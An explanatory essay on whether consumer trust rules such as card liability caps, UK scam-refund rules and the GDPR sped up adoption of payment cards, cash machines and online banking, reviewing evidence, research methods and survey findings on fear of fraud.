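# Did consumer trust rules speed up the adoption of digital technologies? The evidence and what it means for AI assistants

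## What are consumer trust rules, and how can their effect on adoption be measured?

A consumer trust rule is a legal rule meant to make people feel safe using a technology, by limiting their losses, securing their transactions or protecting their data. Governments have written such rules for payment cards, online banking, e-commerce and instant bank transfers, often arguing that people who feel safe will start using these technologies sooner. That argument is about adoption, meaning whether and when people start using a technology, rather than use, meaning how much they do with it afterwards. A refund law, for example, might lead cardholders to buy more expensive things by card without changing the number of cardholders. The question of whether trust rules speed up adoption now also arises for AI assistants, which are general-purpose AI systems that answer, advise or act for a person, including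 by making purchases.

### Four families of rule

The simplest rule is the liability cap, which limits how much a customer can have to pay when someone else misuses their card or account. In the standard example, the US credit-card statute (published on govinfo), a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, meaning payments the account holder did not make or permit. A separate regulation covers debit cards and bank accounts, with a limit that depends on how quickly the customer reports the problem. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card is missing owes no more than $50. According to the regulation's text on eCFR, the bank can hold the customer liable only if it has first disclosed the terms.

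These caps do not protect a customer whom a fraudster has tricked into paying. In *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs*, the security researcher Tyler Moore describes approving a PayPal request for $789.99 in April 2024 because he wrongly thought his wife had bought something. PayPal closed his dispute in under twenty minutes after finding no unauthorised use, which was correct because he had approved the payment himself. This kind of fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, is called an authorised push payment scam. The second family of rules, fraud protections, targets it. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 a claim, and the firm that receives the money bears half the cost. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK Payment Systems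 Regulator commissioned, covers the first year of that rule. The family also includes rules that prescribe security checks, such as strong customer authentication, the European requirement that payers prove their identity in two independent ways.

Electronic-signature laws make online business possible without necessarily favouring the consumer. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a typical example, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because the parties signed it electronically. The Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson complained in *Why Information Security is Hard* that digital-signature laws move the risk of a forged signature from the bank that built the system to the person who supposedly signed.

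The fourth family, data-protection law, governs what firms may do with personal information. Its best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU passed in April 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It lets people see, correct, delete and move the data that firms hold on them, requires firms to report breaches within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global annual revenue, whichever is greater (Johnson 2023, *Economic research on privacy regulation*).

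### From rule to adoption

A cap lowers the loss a person can expect. Creti and Verdier (2011), in *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, put this into a formula for an electronic payment instrument such as a card. In lightly simplified notation, a consumer prefers the card to cash when

b − f − s · x · (1 − q) · L ≥ 0

Here b is the benefit of paying by card, f the fee, x the chance that a fraudster gets hold of the card or its details, q the chance that someone detects the fraud in time, and L the loss. In the model, the law sets s, the share of the loss that the consumer bears. With full protection, s is zero and the last term disappears, whatever the fraud rate.

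Real consumers don't know x or q, so they guess, and some guess too high. The second route is reassurance, since a rule may calm people whose fear exceeds the danger, or let them stop thinking about the danger. The Payment Systems Regulator's *International Fraud Awareness Week*, a release on the regulator's own research, reports that 32% of scam victims said they had lost confidence in new payment methods. But a rule can reassure only people who have heard of it, and ten months into the British refund rule, only about a quarter of adults had.

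The third way trust rules can affect adoption is through firms, and it doesn't depend on consumers knowing about the rules. Whoever pays for fraud has a reason to prevent it. Anderson studied disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was close to impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Moore finds the same pattern in crime reports to the FBI. In 2023 Americans reported losses of $628 million in categories where banks or other intermediaries usually bear the cost, against $11.5 billion in categories where they usually do not. This comparison is only suggestive, because credit-card fraud differs from fake investments and romance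 scams in much more than who pays, and the law may have made banks liable for the crimes they can most easily stop.

How firms share the loss can also affect adoption. In Creti and Verdier's model, raising merchants' share leads some of them to refuse the card. The rest spend more on catching fraud, which makes consumers more willing to pay by card. The net effect on adoption could be positive or negative.

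Legal certainty, the last of the helpful routes, also affects firms. A company may not offer a service if it cannot tell who will bear a loss or whether a court will honour an online contract. American law on business accounts illustrates this uncertainty, because the consumer regulation does not cover companies. In *Clarifying liability for twenty-first-century payment fraud*, Dhameja, Jacob and Porter recount two cases in which criminals took over a firm's online account. PATCO, a construction company, lost more than $270,000. A district court in Maine left the loss with PATCO in 2011, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2012. In 2013, a federal court in Missouri left a $440,000 loss with the customer, Choice Escrow, which had declined its bank's offer of a system requiring two employees to approve each payment. A small business could not have predicted from these rulings whether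 it would bear such a loss.

Trust rules can also slow adoption, because compliance costs money. Frontier Economics estimates that the British rule costs payment firms £44 million to £56 million a year, excluding the refunds themselves. Johnson cites an estimate that complying with the GDPR worked like a 20% tax on storing data. Firms can absorb such costs, raise prices or withdraw the product, and the last two reduce adoption.

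Extra steps take up customers' time. Dhameja and colleagues say that online merchants weigh each additional question at checkout against the shoppers it will annoy. The British evaluation found that stronger controls had added friction to payments in some cases, but it found little sign of wider harm. Surveys can't easily show how much friction people will tolerate. In the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), 83% of adults said they would accept slight delays in return for safety, but they didn't have to wait for a payment when they answered.

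Consumer protection may also create moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears the loss. Dhameja and colleagues describe the argument that cardholders with almost nothing at stake take less care of their cards than of their cash, which leads to more fraud and eventually higher fees for everyone. They also report the counterargument that making consumers bear more of the loss is an unlikely remedy, because it could reduce confidence in cards and the number of payments. The British evidence so far leans against a large effect. Refunded victims told the Payment Systems Regulator that they felt more vigilant afterwards, although people seldom describe themselves as having become careless. Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in consumer behaviour had affected the level of reported scams. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy*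 (2026), a law firm's note on the evaluation, records the regulator's view that there was no evidence of significant moral hazard.

### A worked example

The routes can have opposite effects on the same person's decision to adopt, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. Suppose someone adopts a payment card if its benefit exceeds the hassle plus the loss they expect from fraud. The card is worth $20 a year to them, and the hassle costs them the equivalent of $12. They believe they have a 2% chance each year of losing $1,000, which is an expected loss of $20, but the true chance is 0.2%.

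| Situation | Benefit | Hassle | Feared loss | Fee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $20 | $12 | $20 | none | −$12 |
| $50 cap | $20 | $12 | $1 | none | +$7 |
| Cap, and the bank recovers its cost | $20 | $12 | $1 | $1.90 | +$5.10 |
| The same, plus $6 of security hassle | $20 | $18 | $1 | $1.90 | −$0.90 |
| Cap exists, customer has never heard of it | $20 | $12 | $20 | none | −$12 |

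The cap raises the person's net benefit from −$12 to $7, because they can now lose at most $50, and 2% of $50 is $1. The bank covers the other $950, which costs it $1.90 a year per customer at the true fraud rate. If the bank passes this on as a fee, the person is still $5.10 ahead, but $6 of additional security checks would wipe out that gain.

Almost all of the gain comes from the gap between the feared risk and the true one. If the person had known the true rate, they would have expected to lose $2 without the cap and still come out $6 ahead, so in this example accurate information does nearly as much as the law. The cap itself moves $1.90 of the $2 expected loss from the customer to the bank, which recovers it through a fee. Total losses fall only if the bank responds by preventing fraud.

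A customer who has never heard of the cap stays at −$12. If the bank charges its fee to everyone, that customer drops to −$13.90 and is worse off than before the law.

The example also shows who is open to persuasion. Leave the fee aside, and keep the same 2% fear. A person whose benefit exceeds the hassle by more than $20 adopts without any rule. A person for whom it exceeds the hassle by less than $1 stays away even with the cap, perhaps because no shop nearby takes cards. For them fraud is not the binding constraint, the obstacle that actually holds adoption back, and removing any other obstacle changes little. The cap can move only the people in between. How many there are is an empirical matter and may differ a great deal from one technology to the next. (Someone who dreads a single large loss more than its average cost would value the cap above these figures; the sums assume that they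 don't.)

### Why the effect is hard to see

The ideal test would compare the same country with and without the rule. Researchers can usually only compare a country before and after a rule that covers everyone from the same day. Frontier Economics had this problem when it evaluated the British refund rule. The value of scams fell to about 21% below its 2023 average, a drop worth £73 million a year, but because the rule applied to every payment firm at once, the evaluators could not measure its effect while controlling for everything else that affects fraud. They relied instead on firms' data, interviews and surveys. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* more confidently attributes the fall to the policy.

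Rules also tend to arrive when adoption is already well under way, because legislators rarely write a refund law for a product nobody has. Growth that would have happened anyway then looks like an effect of the rule. Firms that expect a law may also act before it takes effect, so part of its effect falls in the "before" period. Frontier Economics therefore treated the first nine months of 2024, after the regulator had settled the rule's details, as a transition period.

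Private guarantees overlap with public ones. Many card networks have a zero-liability policy, a promise that customers pay nothing for unauthorised payments. Where one applies, a legal cap of $50 adds little, and a study of the cap will measure the effect of the network's promise instead. Creti and Verdier report that consumers in France bore 2.3% of card-fraud losses in 2009, while merchants and banks bore nearly all the rest. Britain had a voluntary refund code before its mandatory rule, and payment firms were already returning 54% of scam losses by value. The rule raised that to 65%. The British figures are therefore evidence about the effect of this increase, and we can learn little from them about the effect of introducing protection where there was none.

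Prices also change, and people respond to them quickly. *Consumer Payment Choice*, Rysman's review of research on how people pay, describes what happened when the Illinois toll authority doubled most cash tolls from 40 to 80 cents in January 2005 but kept the price at 40 cents for drivers with an electronic tag. The tags had been available for six years, and in about four months the number of users rose from 1.2 million to 1.75 million. The authority was also advertising heavily, so the effect of the price change is hard to separate from that of the publicity. If a trust rule for electronic tolls had taken effect that winter, it would have appeared to cause the increase.

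Finally, a rule can change the records that researchers use to judge it. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, used Adobe analytics data from 1,084 firms and found that recorded page views by EU users and website revenue fell by 12% after the GDPR took effect. Part of that fall was real, and part came from changes in what the platform recorded, as when visitors refuse tracking. The choice of date causes a similar problem in British scam figures. The banking trade association counts scam claims when firms close them and showed an increase for 2025, while Frontier Economics counts scams when they happen and found a fall. The evaluators explain the difference by noting that victims, particularly of investment scams, may take a long time to realise they were scammed and make a claim.

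### The research designs

The standard method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group covered by a rule with the change in a similar group not covered. Suppose that card ownership rises from 30% to 50% in a country that adopts a cap and from 25% to 40% in a neighbour that does not. Ownership rose by 20 percentage points in the first country and 15 in the second, so the estimated effect of the cap is 5 percentage points. Johnson explains that the method assumes both groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule, and that the rule did not affect the comparison group.

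The first assumption is less likely to hold for new technologies. Anderson notes that credit cards took almost two decades to take off and that networks of this kind can grow very fast once they do. Two countries at different stages of adoption will not move in parallel, so a gap can open between them even without a rule.

The second assumption fails when firms also apply a rule where it isn't required. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) compares a treated group, made up of EU users on any website and everyone who visits an EU website, with non-EU users on non-EU sites. Sites in the treated group count as treated whether or not they obeyed the law, so the study estimates the effect of the law as firms actually applied it. But some American sites adopted European standards voluntarily. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)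 on Online Tracking* (2024) points out that this makes the two groups more alike and leads to an underestimate of the effect. The method can also overestimate the effect if a rule drives business from the treated group to the comparison group, because it counts the same movement twice.

Researchers can partly separate a rule's effect from other changes. Some compare American states that passed a law early with states that passed one later. Others, including Johnson, have compared websites with the same websites a year earlier, or ranked firms by how heavily a rule affects them. Frontier Economics used a version of this ranking method. It found that scams fell most at the payment firms that had the highest fraud rates beforehand, and took this as a sign that the rule was having an effect. That may be right, but firms with unusually high fraud rates in one year tend to have lower rates the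 next anyway, which would produce some of the same pattern.

Border comparisons apply difference-in-differences to people who live near each other on opposite sides of a border, where only one side has the rule. Neighbours share a local economy, so they make a better match than two whole countries. The main weakness is that other things also change at the border, such as banks, taxes and sometimes language. People also cross the border to shop, and websites usually serve both sides, so the rule can affect both groups.

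Cross-country regressions compare adoption in countries with and without a given rule, adjusting for factors such as income and education. However, countries with strong consumer law also tend to have reliable courts, established banks and good internet connections, and adjustments can't account for every such difference. The whole result can also depend on a few cases. Johnson cites a study in which countries whose data protection the EU had formally recognised had 6% to 14% more digital trade, but the finding came from the recognition of a single partner, the United States, in 2000 and 2016. Rysman raises a related problem with studies that compare households at one moment. When he tracked the same households over time in his own card data and looked only at changes within each, most of his results disappeared.

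Surveys can measure things that laws and payment records don't, including fear. Researchers ask people how they pay and what they think of each method, fit a model to the answers, then simulate a change. One such study, described in Rysman's review, predicted that abolishing credit-card rewards would lead only about 3% of consumers to stop paying by credit card. It also found that beliefs about each method's safety had no detectable effect on how people paid. The study's tentative explanation was that people saw all the methods as equally safe, in which case the data could not show how fear affects their choices. Another problem is that people may call a card safe because they already use it.

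Survey answers also depend heavily on the question. In one survey that Rysman reports, "security" was the top reason debit users gave for how they authorized purchases, both among those who signed (39%) and among those who entered a PIN (44%). In another, which asked debit card users to say in their own words why they used the cards, 3.9% mentioned security. These figures don't directly conflict, because one question was about how people authorized purchases and the other about why they used debit cards, but a researcher with only one of them would get quite a different idea of how much security matters. Rysman, writing around 2009, found almost no regression evidence on security.

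Randomised trials avoid most of these problems. If a company offers a refund guarantee to a randomly chosen half of its new customers, any later difference between the two halves beyond chance comes from the guarantee. But no government will randomly choose which citizens its fraud law protects, so a trial tests a firm's promise or a message about the law instead of the law itself. Trials also don't capture how companies respond to a law. Banks do not raise their fees or rebuild their security because a few thousand people got a guarantee, and in the worked example those two responses decided whether the customer adopted.

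## Did caps on customers' losses speed up cards, cash machines and early online banking?

Congress capped Americans' losses from credit card theft in 1970, and did the same for debit cards and cash machines in 1978. Each cap covered the whole country, and no published study appears to have measured how many people took up a card because of it. The remaining evidence is dates, adoption figures, a comparison with Britain and a long debate about bank security. On this evidence, the caps came too late to start the spread of cards, and Britons adopted cash machines in huge numbers with much weaker protection. It is still unclear whether the caps made adoption somewhat faster.

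### What the American rules promise

The $50 cap on credit-card holders' fraud losses applies however careless they were and however late they report the fraud, according to Furletti (2005), *The Laws, Regulations, and Industry Practices That Protect Consumers...*, a paper on electronic payments for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Cardholders owe nothing for fraudulent purchases made by mail, phone or internet.

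Debit cards and cash machines come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of November 1978 and Regulation E, the rules that put the Act into practice. The Federal Reserve (1979) issued final rules under two sections of the Act the following March. The CFPB's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the current rule with official examples from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has three tiers of customer liability:

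- up to $50, if the customer reports within two business days of learning that the card is missing;
- up to $500, if the customer takes longer;
- no limit on payments made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised payment, if the customer still hasn't reported it.

Suppose a thief steals a debit card on Monday and the owner notices the same day. The thief takes $900 by Wednesday night, when the two business days run out, and another $400 on Thursday. If the owner calls the bank late on Wednesday, they owe $50. If they wait until Friday, they owe $450, which is $50 of the $900 plus the whole $400. If they never read a statement and the thief takes another $2,000 after the 60 days are up, they owe $2,450.

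| When the customer reports | Total stolen | Customer owes | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, within two business days | $900 | $50 | $850 |
| Friday | $1,300 | $450 | $850 |
| After the 60 days | $3,300 | $2,450 | $850 |

The bank loses the same $850 each time. A customer who reports late pays the $50 plus whatever the bank can show an earlier call would have saved. The $500 limit matters only when Thursday's theft is bigger. If the thief had taken $600 that day, the customer would have owed $500 and the bank would have lost $1,000.

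The $450 comes from Regulation E. The 1978 statute, in the U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* section, limits the liability of a customer who reports late to $500 or the amount taken after the two days, whichever is less. Read literally, that means the customer would owe $400. Regulation E adds the $50 from the first two days.

Two features of the American law matter more than the amounts for a comparison with Britain. If a dispute reaches court, the bank must prove that the customer authorised the payment. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, also doesn't increase the customer's liability, and a bank can't use its contract to raise it.

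Few customers pay even the $50, because the card networks' zero-liability policies go further than the law. By 2005 Furletti could name only two situations, both rare, in which a customer was likely to bear a fraud loss. Either a bank could prove that a debit customer had purposely delayed reporting a missing card, or a debit customer had ignored statements for more than two months.

### The claim, tested against the dates

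Furletti makes the popular claim most directly. He argues that consumers are risk-averse and underuse payment products they think are risky, so taking the loss off them builds confidence and gets more people to use cards. The economist Hal Varian also saw the assignment of liability as critical to the growth of credit cards, according to *Security Economics*, Anderson's (2012) memoir of how that field began. Anderson, Bond and Murdoch extended the argument to the internet in *Chip and Spin* (2005), where they wrote that American banks had "thrived" under Regulation E and wondered whether British banks were counting on well-regulated American markets to keep global e-commerce growing. The belief is as old as the debit-card law, since the Federal Reserve (1977) told a congressional committee a year before the Act passed that the need for consumer safeguards was widely recognised.

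Furletti cites how widely people adopted cards as evidence. About three-quarters of American families had a credit card by 2000, and the share of households with a debit card rose from 37% in 1998 to 54% in 2003. These figures are high, but we can't tell from them how much the law contributed.

His own history of the rules makes the claim harder to defend. Credit cards had been on the market for 18 years, and nearly 10% of households owned one, when they first came under federal consumer protection. Counting from the launch of Diners Club in 1950, that was 1968, the year of the Truth in Lending Act, so the 10% figure probably dates from two years before the $50 cap. Millions of people had started using cards before the cap existed.

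Ownership grew much faster afterwards, but it would have done so without any rule if cards followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies. On a standard curve of this kind, a product takes as long to go from 1.2% of households to 10% as from 10% to 50%, so it gains about 9 percentage points in the first period and 40 in the second. A law passed between the two periods would seem to have more than quadrupled growth even if it had no effect.

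The debit card's history supports the claim even less. Banks introduced the card in the mid-1970s, and regulators explicitly covered it in 1984, when they estimated that more than 6 million were in use. Fourteen years later, barely more than a third of households had one. That share then rose by 17 percentage points in five years. The legal cap did not change during that time, so the cap alone can't explain why people adopted the card when they did.

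Furletti observes that American regulators generally wait until a product is somewhat popular before regulating it. Where they do this, adoption leads to regulation. They regulated welfare benefit cards in 1994, when many states already had programmes running. They were still considering rules for payroll cards in 2005, nine years after they first took up the question, by which time nearly 2.2 million workers received their wages that way. Payroll cards are a weak example of consumer choice, though, since the employer usually picks the method.

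The dates are consistent with a more careful claim, that a credit-card law may have made one kind of debit card more attractive decades later. Federal law required credit-card issuers to handle disputes with merchants, so the card networks built systems for chargebacks, the reversal of a card payment after a dispute. When debit cards that customers sign for became popular, the networks could extend chargebacks to them at little extra cost, though no debit-card rule required it. The older networks for PIN debit cards, which grew out of cash machines, had no such systems and mostly didn't build them. Comparing the growth of the two kinds of debit card would be a decent test of whether dispute rights matter to customers, but Furletti doesn't attempt it.

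Fear of loss may also not have been the main obstacle to electronic payments in the 1970s. Americans already had the cheque, which was familiar and left the money in the account until it cleared, while an electronic payment took it at once. At a 1974 conference, Mitchell predicted in *Agendas for Action on The Payments Mechanism* that Congress would set up a national commission on electronic payments within days. Peter Schuck's paper at the same conference was subtitled "A Technology in Search of a Market".

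*Compliance costs and consumer benefits of the electronic fund transfer act* (Schroeder, 1985), a Federal Reserve staff study based on survey evidence, has the title closest to this question. But the law's costs and benefits don't measure its effect on adoption. For example, the cap on losses benefits people whose debit cards are stolen, even if they would have carried the cards without it. Later studies also examined compliance costs. *The Cost of Bank Regulation* (Elliehausen, 1998) reviewed this research for the Federal Reserve and found that the studies varied widely in quality.

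### Britain, where the customer had to prove it

Britain is the obvious comparison, because for years its banks treated disputed withdrawals in the opposite way. Anderson and colleagues explain that a forged signature is void, so in practice British banks paid for fraud on signed card slips. But when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal made with a PIN, the banks replied that their systems were secure, so the customer must be lying or mistaken, or a friend or relative must have used the card.

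Anderson (1993), in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, describes how these "phantom withdrawals" harmed people. In 1985 a teenage girl in Ashton under Lyme pleaded guilty to stealing £40 from her father, because her lawyers told her she had no defence. The bank had made a clerical error, and there had been no theft. In Hastings a bank clerk issued himself an extra card on a woman's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank didn't believe her when she complained, and the truth came out because the clerk felt guilty.

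The banks later adopted a code of practice that accepted the burden of proof. Anderson, in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), calls the change cosmetic, because a bank considered its burden met once it had stated that its computers were working and that it knew of no fraud at that time and place. At about the same time, the banks also limited customers' liability for cash-machine fraud to £50, according to Anderson's undated note *Claims Involving Electronic Payment Systems*. Britain then had a cap much like the American one on paper, but the two countries differed in whether a customer could get a bank to admit that a fraud had happened.

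Britons used cash machines despite the missing protection. Anderson (1994) put the volume at about a billion transactions a year, or some 17 per inhabitant. The banks admitted an error rate of 1 in 34,000, from which he calculated about 30,000 phantom withdrawals and other malfunctions a year. At that rate, someone who used a machine every week would run into an error about once in 650 years. Most people would never have had the problem or known anyone who had, which may be why the missing protection put so few of them off.

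When British banks went online, many wrote the same approach into their contracts. *Who Carries the Risk of Fraud in Online and Internet Banking?*, a summary of a 2000 report for the Foundation for Information Policy Research, quotes some of the terms. Egg held customers responsible for any instruction it acted on before they reported a problem, "even if it was not given by you". Smile had what it called a no-risk policy but would not refund a customer who forgot to click the exit icon. Bank of Scotland treated the correct security codes as sufficient evidence that it was dealing with the customer. The refereed version of the report, *Electronic Commerce* (Bohm, Brown and Gladman, 2000), argues that ordinary customers had no adequate way to protect themselves from this risk and that the terms were arguably unfair. An American bank could not have enforced them, because Regulation E overrides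 the contract.

Online banking should be the better test of the caps, because the American law came almost two decades before the technology, but nobody seems to have run that test. None of these works gives the number of people who banked online in either country. The available dated figures can't be compared because they measure different things. The American figures are the shares of households with credit and debit cards. The British figures are the billion cash-machine transactions of 1994 and a five-fold rise between 1999 and 2005 in card payments made without the card being present. That rise was mostly due to online shopping and took such payments to 10% of credit-card turnover, at a time when Anderson and colleagues thought banks were increasingly trying to push fraud losses onto merchants and customers. A proper comparison would need the share of adults with each product in both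 countries, year by year, starting before 1978.

Even with those figures, comparing two countries would settle little. America and Britain also differed in the number and size of their banks, in their attachment to cheques and in the price of a phone call to an internet provider, so we couldn't tell which difference caused any gap in adoption. The British case does refute the claim that people won't take up a payment technology unless the law protects them, because Britons did so without that protection, though they might have done so a few years sooner under American rules.

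*International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement* (Becker, Hutchings and colleagues, 2016) examined the terms of 30 banks in 25 countries, then tested 151 people in Germany, Britain and the United States on what such terms mean. Only 35% fully understood them. Almost four decades after the Act, the Americans still assumed that their terms were harsher than they were, and tended to be reassured when they read them. The sample is small and the results are weak evidence about the 1980s, but a cap can't reassure people much if they underrate the protection it gives them. Telling people about the rule might reassure them more than the rule alone.

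### Did liability make American banks more secure?

The caps could still have helped adoption if having to pay for fraud led banks to make their systems safer. One would expect such banks to spend more on security, and Ross Anderson's first paper on the subject gives this some support. In 1993 he wrote that liability had helped promote cryptology and video cameras in the United States. Liability had also led to some dishonest claims. These cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year, although British bankers had predicted an avalanche of them.

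A year later Anderson reported that American banks spent less on security than British ones. British banks and building societies protected PINs with hardware security modules, which are dedicated tamper-resistant devices, while most American banks encrypted PINs in software. In places where the risk was higher, such as New York and Los Angeles, American banks used cameras to settle disputes. He concluded that British banks bought the modules largely so they could cite them when disputing customers' claims.

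The finding puzzled Anderson for years. By his own account, Varian suggested in 2000 that the law had let British banks grow careless. This is moral hazard on the part of the bank rather than, as is usual, the customer. The well-known version, in Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security*, is that British banks "spent more on security and suffered more fraud". The common idea that liability made American banks invest more in security therefore gets Anderson's result backwards.

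Anderson gives good examples of the banks' carelessness. Thieves in England watched people enter their PINs, picked up the receipts they threw away and copied the full account numbers onto blank cards. A technician had used the same method in New York several years earlier to steal over $80,000. The English bank that suffered most stopped printing the full number on receipts only in mid-1992, after Anderson had repeated the fraud on television. Another bank advised customers to hide their PIN as a four-letter word in a grid of random letters. Only about two dozen words would fit a typical grid, so a thief with three attempts had a 1 in 8 chance of guessing the PIN instead of 1 in 3,333.

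But this is weak evidence that liability caused the difference. The spending comparison covers only one kind of equipment and gives no totals for either country. Anderson got much of his material as an expert for customers suing British banks, so it is a poor guide to how common the failures were. *Chip and Spin* records that investigators eventually traced a wave of British phantom withdrawals in 1992–94 to one criminal gang. And in 1993 Anderson judged that Italy had the worst card forgery, at almost 0.5% of cash-machine turnover. He attributed this to bogus machines and to the fact that most real ones were not connected to the banks' computers, and did not mention who was liable.

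The late arrival of chip cards in America is a problem for Anderson's theory that liability makes banks good at security, since American banks were the liable ones. Britain had chip cards with PINs in its shops by 2005, but *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction for Payment Card Security?* (Cooper and Zywicki, 2017) describes American networks as still replacing the magnetic stripe twelve years later. Anderson's side replies that chips were less effective than they looked. France adopted them about a decade before Britain and cut fraud by less than it had hoped, while Spain cut fraud further without chips by checking every transaction online. Anderson's *Failures on fraud* (2008) adds that Europe's chip cards had not brought the predicted fall in losses, because some kinds of fraud had dropped while others had grown rapidly. American banks may have judged that chips weren't worth the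 money. The delay therefore doesn't refute Anderson's theory, but chip cards are a weak test of it because it can fit both early and late adoption.

Furletti's figures from inside the United States are better evidence for the general principle, because the law and the customers are the same throughout. Card issuers bore most of the fraud in physical shops, and they had cut it to about 0.05% of the value of card payments, a record low. Internet and catalogue merchants bore the fraud on remote purchases, which ran at about 1.8% of online sales. Part of that gap exists because a card is harder to check when nobody can see it. But Furletti also argues that issuers had little reason to help, because if they spent $1 billion on a system that permanently cut internet fraud by 80%, the merchants would get the benefit. Liability seems to have made issuers careful about the losses they bore, but the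 cap on customers' losses did not determine whether the issuer or the merchant bore the rest.

### Why protected customers ignore safer technology

Caps on losses may help people adopt a card, but they also leave cardholders little reason to adopt anything that makes the card safer. Furletti's example is Verified by Visa, which asked online shoppers to prove who they were. Visa used price incentives to bring in many more merchants, but had enrolled less than 1% of its American cards. A cardholder who owes nothing for internet fraud gains nothing by signing up, and has an extra step at checkout. Furletti didn't expect this to change unless the rules changed.

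Somebody still has to pay for the fraud that a safer system would have stopped. Furletti counts about $3 billion a year in direct losses on American credit and debit cards, plus $1 billion to $2 billion that credit-card issuers spent on handling fraud, errors and disputes. That comes to at least $12 a year for every active card. He expects customers to pay this through fees, interest rates and shop prices, so careful customers would pay as well as careless ones.

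Customers wouldn't necessarily take more care if the law made them pay. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which bank customers regularly shared, reused and wrote down their PINs although their contracts told them not to. Remembering several PINs is hard, and so is running errands for a relative without borrowing their card. If people break the rules even when they could lose a refund, a higher cap on their losses would probably shift more of the losses to them without preventing much fraud. The low enrolment in Verified by Visa supports a narrower point, that customers who are already protected from losses won't volunteer for extra steps. A bank or regulator that wants them to use a safer system may have to make it compulsory or no more trouble than the old one.

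## Does fear of fraud stop people from paying and banking online?

How much a cap on losses can speed up adoption depends on how many people stay away for fear of fraud. Much of the evidence comes from a yearly survey that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston began in 2008, which asks Americans how they pay and what they think of each payment method. Respondents nearly always rank security as the most important feature of a payment method. Yet their opinions of a method's cost or convenience usually predict whether they have it, or how much they use it, better than their opinions of its security. Fear does seem to keep some people away from debit cards and online bill payment, but the Boston economists' estimates suggest the number is small.

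### What people rank first and what they choose

Stavins (2013), in *Security of Retail Payments*, analysed the 2010 survey of 2,102 adults. Over 70% of them ranked security first or second among six features of a payment method. The others were cost, convenience, record keeping, acceptance by shops and ease of setup. Respondents also rated each payment method on these features from 1 to 5. For security, 1 meant "very risky" and 5 meant "very secure".

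People who thought a payment method was secure were more likely to have or use it. Of those who thought debit cards very secure, 94.2% had one, against 66.6% of those who thought them very risky. For paying bills through a bank's website, the shares were 71.5% and 24.8%. But the ratings may partly result from use. *How Do Consumers Make Their Payment Choices?* (Stavins, 2017), a review of the research, cites a Dutch study in which people's liking for a payment method influenced how safe they judged it. Fear also can't be the only reason people don't pay bills online, because more than a quarter of those who thought it very secure didn't do it.

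To measure the effect of fear more closely, Stavins first converted each rating into a relative one. She divided a payment method's rating by the rating of each alternative, took the logarithm of each ratio, and averaged the results. Suppose two people both rate debit cards 2 for security. If one rates every other method 4, that person's relative rating for debit cards is ln(2/4), or −0.69. If the other rates every other method 1, the relative rating is ln(2/1), or +0.69, because that person considers debit cards the safest method.

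Her model has two stages. The first estimates the chance that a person has a payment method, given their relative ratings, age, income and other characteristics. The second covers only people who have the method and estimates what share of their monthly payments they make with it. People who get a card probably differ from those who don't in ways that the survey doesn't record, so the second stage includes a correction calculated from the first. Stavins assumed that the trouble of setting a method up affects whether people get it but not how much they use it, which helps to separate the two stages.

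In the first stage, people who rated a method's security higher were more likely to have a debit card, to pay bills through their bank's website, and to pay by giving a company their bank account number. Among people who had adopted one of these methods, the security rating didn't predict how much they used it. For cash, cheques and credit cards, the rating had a small effect on use and no reliable effect on adoption. Even where security predicted adoption, its effect was usually smaller than that of other features. For debit cards, the coefficient on security was 0.36, against 0.74 for cost and 0.90 for convenience. Giving more weight to the features that each person had ranked highest didn't change this order.

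Stavins then simulated raising each person's security rating for one method by a point, except for ratings already at 5, and calculated how many people would have the method. The last column below shows the increase as a share of the people who didn't have it.

| Payment method | Predicted adoption | After the improvement | Gain (percentage points) | Share of non-adopters won over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
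| Debit card | 80.05% | 82.61% | 2.56 | 13% |
| Online bill payment | 53.24% | 55.23% | 1.99 | 4% |
| Payment by account number | 70.47% | 72.26% | 1.79 | 6% |
| Credit card | 82.02% | 81.47% | −0.55 | none |

The fall for credit cards comes from a coefficient that was not statistically different from zero. The gain for debit cards is small compared with the 80% of consumers who already had one, though it would still bring in about one in eight of those who didn't. A one-point rise in the security rating is also a large change, because it would turn every "risky" into "neither risky nor secure" and every "secure" into "very secure". Stavins also assumed that consumers would notice the improvement, though she doubted they always would.

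People rank security first, yet it has little effect on which payment method they choose. This may be partly because they see little difference in security between the methods, an explanation given in Rysman's review and supported by Stavins's findings. Average security ratings ran only from 2.58 for payments by account number to 3.18 for online bill payment, and they varied less than ratings of any other feature. Similarly, most air travellers would probably rank safety above price, yet they choose flights by price because they think the airlines are about equally safe.

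The ratings are also unstable. In each pair of consecutive years from 2008 to 2011, only about 35% of the people who answered both times gave credit cards the same security rating. Some of the others had presumably changed their minds, but some were probably guessing. Guesses weaken the measured link between fear and behaviour, so the true effect of security may be larger than the model's estimate.

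### Losing money or losing privacy

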